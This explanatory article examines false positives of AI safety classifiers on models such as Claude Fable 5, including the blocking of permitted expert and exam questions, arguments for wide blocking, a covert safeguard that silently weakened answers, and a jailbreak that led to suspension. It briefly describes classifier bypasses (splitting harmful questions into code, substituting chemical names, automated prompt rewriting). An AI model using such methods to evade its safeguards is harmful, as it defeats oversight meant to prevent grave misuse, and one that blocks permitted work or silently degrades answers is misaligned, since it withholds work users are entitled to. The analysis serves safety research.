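# False positives of AI safety filters and their cost to expert users

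## What safety filters do and how their mistakes are counted

A safety filter, which engineers usually call a classifier, is an automated system, separate from the main AI model, that checks users' requests or the model's answers and allows or blocks them. Companies that offer powerful AI models, including Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), run these filters mainly where a model's help could contribute to grave harm: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and attacks on computer systems. The filters also block people who mean no harm, many of whom work in the fields the filters cover, such as vaccine research or security testing. People disagree about how often this happens and what companies should do about it, and they rely on a few published percentages that measure different things.

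The filter is usually a separate, smaller AI model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company writes rules that sort content into guarded and allowed, prepares training examples from those rules, and trains the filter on them. The filter then scores each piece of text and acts when the score reaches a threshold the company has chosen. With a lower threshold, the filter catches more misuse but also acts on more harmless text. Each time the filter acts, rightly or wrongly, is called a trigger.

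### Where a filter sits

A filter on the request checks the user's message before the model answers. A filter on the answer checks the model's text as it appears and can cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an older pair of Anthropic's filters and found ways past both. Attackers got past the request filter by scattering the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and telling the model to reassemble them. They got past the answer filter by having the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, which the filter could not interpret without seeing the request.

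Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a filter that considers the request and the answer together, which they call an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches as the model produces it, taking the request into account each time.

Filters are one of several safety layers. Companies also train the main model to decline dangerous requests, and a user who gets a refusal may not know which layer produced it. A count of filter triggers does not include the model's own refusals.

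### What follows a trigger

The simplest consequence is refusal, in which the user gets an error message and no answer. Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also used fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its strongest generally available model at the time, in June 2026, the system passed blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user so. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, whose suspicious traffic went to GPT-5.2. Fallback is less disruptive than refusal, but it does little for users who need the stronger model. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

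Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives.

A company can also act against the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn a user it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit or end the user's access. The policy adds that running into a block is not by itself a sign of a violation. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI applied its checks to whole accounts and planned to move to checking single requests in most cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its later model GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter boundary for accounts the company judges to be higher risk, so two people can send the same words and get different answers. Users who think the company has made a mistake can send feedback, but according to an OpenAI help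 page, this does not immediately lift checks on the account.

### Why the same request can protect or harm

In biology and computer security, dangerous requests often look the same as useful ones, which makes filters much harder to build. Knowledge or work that serves both protection and attack is called dual use.

Anthropic's August 2026 post gives live vaccines as its clearest biological example, since scientists who make one have to grow the pathogen it is meant to prevent. Its other example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Without context, a request for help with either job could look like a request about a poison or a weapon.

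In computer security, the standard case is the search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an intruder in. Defenders and attackers can run the same scan of a company's code, defenders to repair the flaws and attackers to exploit them. When Anthropic set out the categories of its cybersecurity filters, it said the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text that the filter reads may not include either fact. A user can state a legitimate purpose, but an impostor can falsely claim the same one.

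### One filter, three percentages

Suppose a million requests reach a model and 10 of them are malicious. The filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly triggers on 0.05% of the rest. On average, it makes 9.5 correct catches and about 500 mistakes, for a total of roughly 510 triggers.

The false-positive rate is the share of allowed requests that trigger the filter (500 out of 999,990, or 0.05%). Precision is the share of triggers that fall on content the filter was meant to stop (9.5 out of 509.5, or about 2%). The refusal rate is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks, rightly or wrongly (509.5 out of a million, or 0.051%).

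So one filter leaves 99.95% of harmless requests alone, and yet about 98% of its triggers are mistakes. Both statements are true. The gap comes from the base rate, the share of malicious requests in the traffic. If *p* is that share, *s* the share of malicious requests that the filter catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is 10 in a million, a higher catch rate barely improves precision. A filter that caught all 10 malicious requests would still have a precision of only 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.005%, would raise precision to 16%. If 1,000 requests in the million were malicious, the original filter's precision would be about 66%.

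A filter with low precision can still be useful. This one narrows the search for malicious requests from a million requests to about 510. But a single trigger is weak evidence against a person, since more than fifty harmless requests trigger the filter for every malicious one. A company that suspended accounts after one trigger would mostly suspend innocent customers.

The 10 in a million is an assumption that outsiders have no good way to check. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% on live traffic in December 2025, for the filter they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure is a refusal rate, the share of queries refused, although the paper also uses the term "false positives". A company can count refusals automatically, but to calculate a false-positive rate, someone has to judge which triggers were wrong. Using the refusal rate in place of the false-positive rate is harmless in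 the worked example, because malicious requests are so rare that the two rates are nearly equal, but it fails when the policy itself covers a lot of legitimate work.

### Mistakes and policy

A false positive occurs when a filter triggers on content that the company's policy is meant to allow. An intended block occurs when it triggers on content that the policy is meant to stop, even if the user has a legitimate purpose. The two have different causes, though the blocked user may find them equally annoying.

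A programmer can trigger a pure false positive by pasting in a git commit hash, the string of letters and digits that identifies a saved version of some code. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that such strings can set off a filter built to stop weapons of mass destruction, because they resemble the ciphers that attackers use. Anthropic does not want that block, but it does intend to block the work of penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems and report how they did it. Its categories for Fable 5 place this work under "high-risk dual use", along with writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and the company blocks it until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be acting in good faith.

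The programmer needs a better filter, which could come from clearer rules, more training examples, or a button for reporting errors. The penetration tester needs a change of policy or an exemption, because a filter that enforced the current policy perfectly would still block them every time. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* addresses both cases, with an application for verified access for people who do dual-use work and a form for reporting blocks that seem wrong.

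The worked case shows how badly the usual percentages reflect this. Suppose the filter and the 10 malicious requests stay the same, but the policy also covers dual-use work, and 1,000 of the million requests are dual-use ones from legitimate professionals. The filter flags 95% of those too.

| Measure | Policy covers malicious requests only | Policy also covers 1,000 legitimate dual-use requests |
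|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Precision | about 2% | about 66% |
| Refusal rate | 0.051% | 0.146% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | about 500 | about 1,450 |

The false-positive rate is unchanged and precision looks excellent, but the number of legitimate requests blocked has almost tripled. A company could publish the first two rows in good faith and still omit the professionals whose requests were blocked.

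Companies' announcements often don't separate the two kinds of block. Anthropic reported that its August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% in its own testing. The reduction was mostly in everyday health questions, education and clinical tasks. Anthropic deliberately kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a virologist may have noticed little change. For the next version of the model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claimed 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and attributed part of the fall to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. That part came from a change in what the company permits, so it doesn't show whether the filter got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

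The boundary also shifts. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 included malware reverse engineering, or taking malicious software apart to see how it works, among the benign uses its filters are not meant to block. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned users of the company's generally available models that the filters might interrupt malware analysis, and advised professionals to apply for verified access. The two pages cover different models, and the company may have changed its mind in between. Either way, an analyst blocked in October would have trouble knowing whether to report an error or apply for an exemption.

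Companies also deliberately block some requests that they judge very likely harmless, as a safety margin against missing harmful ones. Anthropic still counts these blocks as false positives.

### Requests, sessions and users

Published rates also differ in what they count. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reported that an earlier filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. OpenAI gave no number for GPT-5.3-Codex and said only that it expected its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". All of these are the companies' statements about their own products.

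A session contains many requests, and one trigger is enough to mark the whole session. If each request independently has a 0.05% chance of triggering the filter, a session of 20 requests has a 1% chance of at least one trigger. An automated coding task that sends 200 requests has a chance of nearly 10%, and a user who sends 1,000 requests in a month has a 39% chance of triggering the filter at least once.

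The same arithmetic can convert a rate per session into a rate per request. Fable 5's ceiling of 5% applies to sessions, while Sonnet 4.5's 0.05% applies to requests. If a session has 20 independent requests, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests, which is about five times Sonnet 4.5's rate, not the hundred times that the raw percentages suggest. Much of the remaining difference could be due to policy, since Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, while Sonnet 4.5's filter guarded only against weapons of mass destruction.

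Comparing rates measured in different units can also exaggerate a company's improvement. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper and call it substantially lower, although one figure counts queries and the other conversations. A fairer comparison is with their rebuilt version of the older filters, which refused 0.073% of production queries in the same table. Measured against that figure, the reduction is about a third, rather than the almost nine-tenths implied by the comparison with 0.38%.

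A filter's trigger rate depends on whether escalations count as triggers or only refusals do. The Sonnet 4.5 system has two stages. The first, which uses less compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful second stage, which refused only a small fraction of it. Users never noticed the other escalations, so the 0.05% refusal rate is the right figure for their experience.

Triggers do not fall at random, although the conversions above assume they do. If the million requests came from 1,000 people who sent 1,000 each, and the 500 mistakes fell at random, they would affect about 390 people, most of them only once. If the mistakes all fell on ten people whose work resembles misuse, each would encounter 50 in a month, and the rate per request would still be 0.05%.

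People disagree about what to do for those ten. Some would accept a wide margin of error because they think a single missed misuse could be catastrophic. Others would narrow the filter to requests where the model gives an attacker real help beyond what other available tools already offer. A third group would relax the filter for users whose identity and work the company has verified.

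## Why a small share of traffic can be a large share of an expert's work

The rates companies publish are averages over everyone who uses a model, and most of those people never ask about viruses or software exploits. An expert's rate can be hundreds of times higher. How much higher depends on experts' share of traffic and how often the filter triggers on everyone else.

### From the average to the expert's rate

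Let *s* be the experts' share of all requests, *f*(experts) the share of their requests that trigger the filter, and *f*(others) the same share for everyone else. The overall trigger rate *r* is a weighted average:

*r* = *s* · *f*(experts) + (1 − *s*) · *f*(others).

Suppose *r* is 0.05%, the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose also that experts send 0.1% of requests and that the filter triggers on 0.01% of everyone else's. A million requests then produce 500 triggers. About 100 of these come from the 999,000 requests that non-experts send. The other 400, or about 80% of the total, come from the 1,000 requests that experts send, so the filter blocks about 40% of experts' requests.

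Only the 0.05% overall rate was measured. The other two inputs are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The table below varies only the rate for everyone else, keeping the overall rate at 0.05% and the experts' share at 0.1%.

| Trigger rate for everyone else | Trigger rate for experts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 40% |
| 0.03% | 20% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% |

Non-experts would hardly notice the difference between the rows. Someone who sends 1,000 requests a month would trigger the filter about once in ten months at 0.01%, and about once in two months at 0.05%. But experts would have 40% of their requests blocked in the first case and almost none in the second. Nobody can tell from the published average alone which case is true.

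The average does limit how high the experts' rate can be. Since *f*(others) cannot be less than zero, *f*(experts) can be at most *r*/*s*, which is 50% in this example. If experts sent 10% of the traffic, the filter could block at most 0.5% of their requests, and the published average would be reassuring. But once a group's share of traffic is as small as the trigger rate, the limit reaches 100%, meaning the filter could be blocking every request the group sends.

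Calculating the group's own trigger rate would require one more figure, the share of all triggers that fall on the group. Dividing that share by the group's share of traffic and multiplying by the overall trigger rate, *r*, gives the group's rate. In the example, 80% divided by 0.1% is 800, and 800 times 0.05% is 40%.

Even the 40% is an average over different kinds of requests. A virologist also asks for help with emails, budgets and charts, which don't trigger the filter. If 40% of her requests are about virology, a trigger rate of 40% can mean that the filter blocks all of those and nothing else. The 40% also includes requests the filter is meant to block.

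### Long tasks

Many people now give a model whole tasks that take dozens of steps, and the filter checks new text at each step. If each step independently has the same chance *p* of triggering the filter, the chance of at least one trigger in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% chance per step, a 50-step task has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of interruption. To give that task a 95% chance of finishing without interruption, the company would have to cut the rate per step to about 0.1%. At the 40% rate of the worked example, even a five-step task would have a 92% chance of interruption.

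How much an interruption disrupts a task depends on what the software does next. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation in the Claude apps that falls back to an Opus model stays there until the user switches it back. One trigger can therefore affect every later step. In a 50-step task with a 2% chance of a trigger per step and a user who never switches back, the stronger model would complete about 31 steps on average and the weaker one the other 19, yet the task would add at most one to a count of triggers.

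When a request is blocked on Anthropic's Messages API (its interface for developers), by contrast, the default is to give a reason without automatic fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Developers who want the task to continue must write code for it or opt in to fallback.

However, real triggers are not independent. Anthropic's help page says that the filters check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. A file that triggers the filter at one step may still be in the conversation at the next. The page also warns that a user who switches back to the stronger model may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation. Users also tend to stay on one subject, so someone who asks about a virus at step 11 will probably still be asking about it at step 12. The Executive Brief's *Claude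 Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes fallbacks that customers and researchers reported on their first message, and material loaded in advance may explain some of these.

When triggers cluster in a few tasks, an estimate based on the average trigger rate overstates how many tasks the filter interrupts overall, but badly understates the interruptions for someone who does those tasks. For example, 100 tasks of 50 steps each, with an average trigger rate of 2% per step, produce 100 triggers. Scattered at random, these would interrupt about 64 tasks, but if they all fall on ten tasks about guarded subjects, ten triggers each, they interrupt only those ten. The trigger rate in those tasks is then 20% per step, so a person who does all ten can expect an interruption in practically every one, rather than in 64% of them.

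Clustering also makes conversions from session rates to request rates unreliable. The earlier estimate that 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests assumed that requests trigger the filter independently of one another. If every request in the affected sessions triggers the filter, the rate per request is 5%.

### What is known about Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, based on what it called early data. The figure covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers at scale to train a competing model. The Hacker News pointed out that the figure includes correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false-positive rate.

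The figure is a poor guide to how often experts had fallbacks. Under the ceiling formula, any group that accounted for less than 5% of sessions could have had a fallback in every one of them without pushing the average above 5%. Anthropic planned something close to this for biologists. It said at launch that it had arranged for most requests related to biology and chemistry to go to the weaker model. In an August post announcing a narrower filter, it said the launch setting had blocked almost all biology queries.

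Security professionals also had to expect many blocks. Besides penetration testing, which the policy is meant to stop, Anthropic blocks "a large fraction" of what it calls low-risk dual use, including testing the encryption protocols that protect web traffic and finding flaws that other tools can already find. According to the help page, people who use the model for cybersecurity should expect high fallback rates, but the page doesn't include a number.

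The June figure also went out of date quickly. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension, it added a filter that the company said flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. That would have raised the rate for programmers, while the August update lowered it for people with everyday biology questions.

Anthropic's launch announcement does not break down the 5% by profession or field. The closest thing to a comparison is a billing rule. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, but only in biology, distillation and AI development, because its false-positive rates were lowest there as of September 2026. The rule does not include the rates themselves. A lower false-positive rate in biology also does little for a virologist, because most of her blocked requests are intended blocks and do not count as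 false positives.

OpenAI said its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex would affect a very small portion of traffic, but it also did not break that portion down by profession. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google has published such a breakdown elsewhere.

### Two tests from outside the company

A small test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a rough idea of how unevenly the filters worked across subjects. The tester took the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for AI models. The tester sent each of the 120 questions to Fable 5 in a separate session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer, and then sent the same questions to Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. Opus answered all 120, and Fable 5's filters blocked 43.

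| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one on natural selection in giraffes and one on how long muscles take to restore an energy store after hard exercise. Opus answered the same questions under the same conditions, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable 5's filters rather than the testing software.

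The report has no named author or date and shows no sign of outside review. Its overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, half of which were in biology, chemistry or medicine, so it does not estimate the rate any real user would encounter. The samples are also small. The tester emphasizes that the filters blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The test also counts the virology blocks as false positives, although Anthropic intended its policy to block virology.

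The zero for computer security also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic says its cybersecurity filters are not meant to block education and certification, which include exam questions. A penetration tester asks the model to break into a system, which no multiple-choice question does.

A one-off test like this can be out of date within days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" went to the weaker model the day after the launch, but that Fable 5 answered it normally later that week.

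Results from Vals AI, which runs its own benchmark tests of AI models, show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI ran its suite with fallback switched on, so that Opus 4.8 retried whatever Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the overall index, and counting every refusal as a failure lowered that score only to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

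Only questions that Opus went on to answer correctly could lower the score in this way, so the filters must have blocked at least 38% of the GPQA questions. These are exam questions, not laboratory work, but they show how a small overall loss can hide heavy blocking of expert questions. A user who looked only at the overall index would have seen a loss of about a fifth of a percentage point.

### The hidden safeguard on AI development

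Anthropic once published an estimate of how concentrated a safeguard's effects would be. The estimate concerned AI researchers and developers, and users were not supposed to notice the safeguard.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the first version of Fable 5's system card, which described a limit on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were pipelines for initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective, without telling the user or handing the request to another model. It would do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, or retraining a small part of the model. The company estimated that this would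 affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, and nearly all the affected requests were theirs, the safeguard would weaken the answers to at least 30% of their requests. But companies that train language models probably use Claude far more than the average customer. If they sent 3% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect 1% of their requests. Anthropic gave the share of organisations but not their share of traffic, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual percentage.

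Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally risky systems faster, possibly without comparable safeguards. The company's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but those terms do little to stop people willing to break them.

Objections came within hours of the launch on 9 June, many from people who thought their own work might be affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of them in Fortune. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, called the policy appalling. Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase its own power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said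 the limits would also hold back people who develop AI for research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that the safeguard would affect few users but was concerned about which users those were. He regards the small number of people who study and build AI outside the leading companies as crucial to keeping the technology safe, so a low share of traffic did not reassure him. The visible filters on biology and cybersecurity troubled him much less. He wrote that they could be frustrating but that Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them, and he asked why it had not done the same for AI research.

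The LessWrong post raised a more practical problem. Users can report a false positive only if they know it happened. If the safeguard is hidden, they may notice a poor answer but cannot tell whether the safeguard weakened the model or the model was simply wrong, so the company loses complaints that would help it correct its filter. The writer had asked friends in AI safety research whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. Almost none could say, and they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 as a result. On this account, the policy could affect far more than 0.03% of traffic, because people whose requests would not have triggered it also stayed away.

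Late on 10 June, Anthropic agreed to make flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as they did in biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the filters.

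Anthropic's reasoning about visibility is plausible. The LessWrong post describes an automated attack, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on whether the filter flagged the last version. Each visible block therefore gives the attacker useful information. To withstand such an attack, a company probably has to block more of the harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. But the post also raises the question of why Anthropic had not used hidden safeguards against biological weapons or cyberattacks if they resist attack better, since a successful attack there would seem to matter more. Nobody outside the company could have checked the claim of very few false positives while the safeguard was hidden.

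On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card, replacing its estimate that the filters would affect 0.03% of traffic with a statement that they should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The filters did block some requests they were not meant to. A reader of the LessWrong post reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said he would not have known without the notice, because the answer was good.

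## The case for blocking widely

Anthropic released Fable 5 expecting its biology filter to block a large number of harmless questions. It wrote in August 2026 that it had accepted these false positives because misuse in a field like biology "could potentially be catastrophic". The argument for blocking widely is that wrongly allowing a request could, at worst, lead to an epidemic or a blackout, while wrongly blocking one leaves a user with a weaker answer or none.

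### When a block is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *L* the loss if the filter misses a harmful request, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Letting the request through has an expected loss of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

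The fraction on the right is the threshold, *t*. If a miss did as much harm as a mistaken block, *t* would be 50%, and the filter would block only requests that were more likely harmful than not. If a miss did 100 times as much harm, *t* would be about 1%. At 10,000 times, *t* is 1 in 10,001, so the filter should block a request that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being harmful. Out of 10,000 such requests, 9,999 are harmless, but blocking them all does slightly less harm than allowing them all.

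People who hold this view therefore don't see low precision as a failure. The filter in the earlier example made about 500 mistaken blocks and 9.5 correct ones, so it is worth having if one miss does more harm than about 53 mistaken blocks.

The rule also limits how wide a filter should be. Suppose the company lowers that filter's threshold, so that it catches 9.8 of the 10 malicious requests instead of 9.5 and makes 5,000 mistakes instead of 500. The change adds 4,500 mistakes for 0.3 of a catch, or 15,000 mistakes per extra catch. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a mistake, the company has gone too far. An outsider who knew only the filter's overall precision could not tell, because the filter still averages about 510 mistakes per catch, well below 10,000.

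When the threshold for blocking is low, very little evidence is enough to justify a block. Suppose 1 in 100,000 requests is malicious. If a request mentions a subject that comes up ten times as often in malicious requests as in harmless ones, the chance that it is malicious rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is enough to block it. Much of a virologist's ordinary vocabulary would probably raise the chance by at least that much.

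Fallback strengthens the case by lowering *C*. At launch, Anthropic described an answer from Opus 4.8 as a far better experience than a refusal. If a fallback is a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold falls to about a fifth of what it was, and a wider filter becomes worthwhile.

### Why a narrow filter might not be enough

Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, the company said it was no longer certain this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and it was concerned about well-resourced attackers who wanted help with high-risk biological research.

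Anthropic gave the example of a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. It asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's strongest models did better than specialised protein models, although the company had not explicitly trained them for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter that detects only talk of weapons would miss a request for this kind of prediction.

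Attackers can also adapt. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. If a company allows every request that looks like vaccine research, attackers have a reason to disguise theirs that way, and *p* rises for those requests. A filter tuned on past traffic could then be too lenient.

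This is a good reason not to rely on how harmless a request looks. But the evidence is about what the models can do and what some states want. Neither announcement includes the number of people who tried to use Claude in this way, so *p* is still a guess.

### The safety margin

For the same reason, Anthropic keeps a safety margin. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, it made the margin in cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch.

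The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and seriously harmful ones score 80 or more. An attacker finds a way to lower any request's score by 20 points. If the filter blocks everything from 75 up, the attacker can get answers to harmful requests that would have scored as high as 94. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the same trick works only on requests that would have scored below 60, none of which are seriously harmful.

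However, the filter also blocks every honest request that scores between 40 and 74. A better trick can still defeat it: one that lowered scores by 50 points would let through requests that should have scored up to 89. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful answers at once, and it thinks nobody can rule them out completely.

Tests before the launch found Fable 5's safeguards hard to beat. Anthropic reported that people in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. An outside partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. It is unclear how much of this was due to the margin, because the announcement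 compares Fable 5 with other models and not with a version that had a narrower filter.

### The four categories in cybersecurity

In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity filters should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
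| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, security assessments of industrial control systems | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, investigating an intrusion | Allow it; any blocks are probably false positives |

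The categories depend on *L* and *C* more than on *p*. Anthropic prohibits activities that it thinks help attackers far more than defenders. It admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading security software, but prohibits them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. High-risk dual-use work can also do great harm, but it is part of security professionals' daily work, so blocking it disrupts more legitimate work.

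Anthropic wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, but it treats searches for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as low risk. Fixing a vulnerability that someone has already identified is benign. The company wants to leave room for this work because it believes defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a vulnerability and reports it responsibly.

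These distinctions are difficult to apply. A programmer who asks the model to check some code doesn't know in advance what it will find, and a filter can't determine this from the request alone. The boundary also moves as competing models improve, because a flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June may be easy for other models to find by December. A wide margin lets the company block uncertain cases without settling each one.

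The low-risk category is the most confusing for users. A researcher who is blocked from testing an encryption protocol cannot tell whether the filter misclassified the request or worked as the company intended.

### Releasing the model sooner

Anthropic did not have a precise biology filter ready in June 2026. The company later said that waiting until it had made much more progress would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. During a delay, all users would have had to use an older model such as Opus 4.8, which is also what biologists got when the broad filter blocked them. So compared with a delay, the broad filter left biologists no worse off and most other users better off.

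Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. Nobody could use Fable 5 for about 19 of those days because of the suspension described below. If the filter would have taken just as long to improve without a launch, other users gained roughly 40 days with the stronger model.

Earlier release is probably the most persuasive argument for blocking widely, but it holds only if the broad filter is robust, because nobody could have misused Fable 5 while Anthropic waited. It also justifies the blocks only for as long as the company would otherwise have held the model back, so it could not justify those that remained on virology and similar research after 7 August. The company also earns money from an early launch, and once most customers have the model, it has less commercial reason to finish the work for the rest.

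### Fable 5 from 9 June to 1 July 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The same day, it gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

*The week that changed AI*, a Fortune article by Nolan and Sebastian Herrera (2026), describes how the finding reached the government. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' models also worried him. On Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the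 problem or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

The department then imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Jimmy Goodrich, a policy researcher at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" because it even stopped Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from doing their research (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*).

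The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, no leading company could release a new one. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, replied on X that the government and the partner who had reported the bypass considered it serious. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had imposed the controls reluctantly.

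The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that security experts thought Anthropic would need weeks to fix the problem, and that new jailbreaks might appear afterwards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks in these models. If she is right, no filter, however wide, can satisfy a government that tolerates no bypasses.

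Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, where requests are very unlikely to be harmful, which would mean the margin had worked as intended.

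Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. The tests also cover only what Amazon reported. An official who learned of a bypass two days after the launch could not yet know whether it would lead to anything worse.

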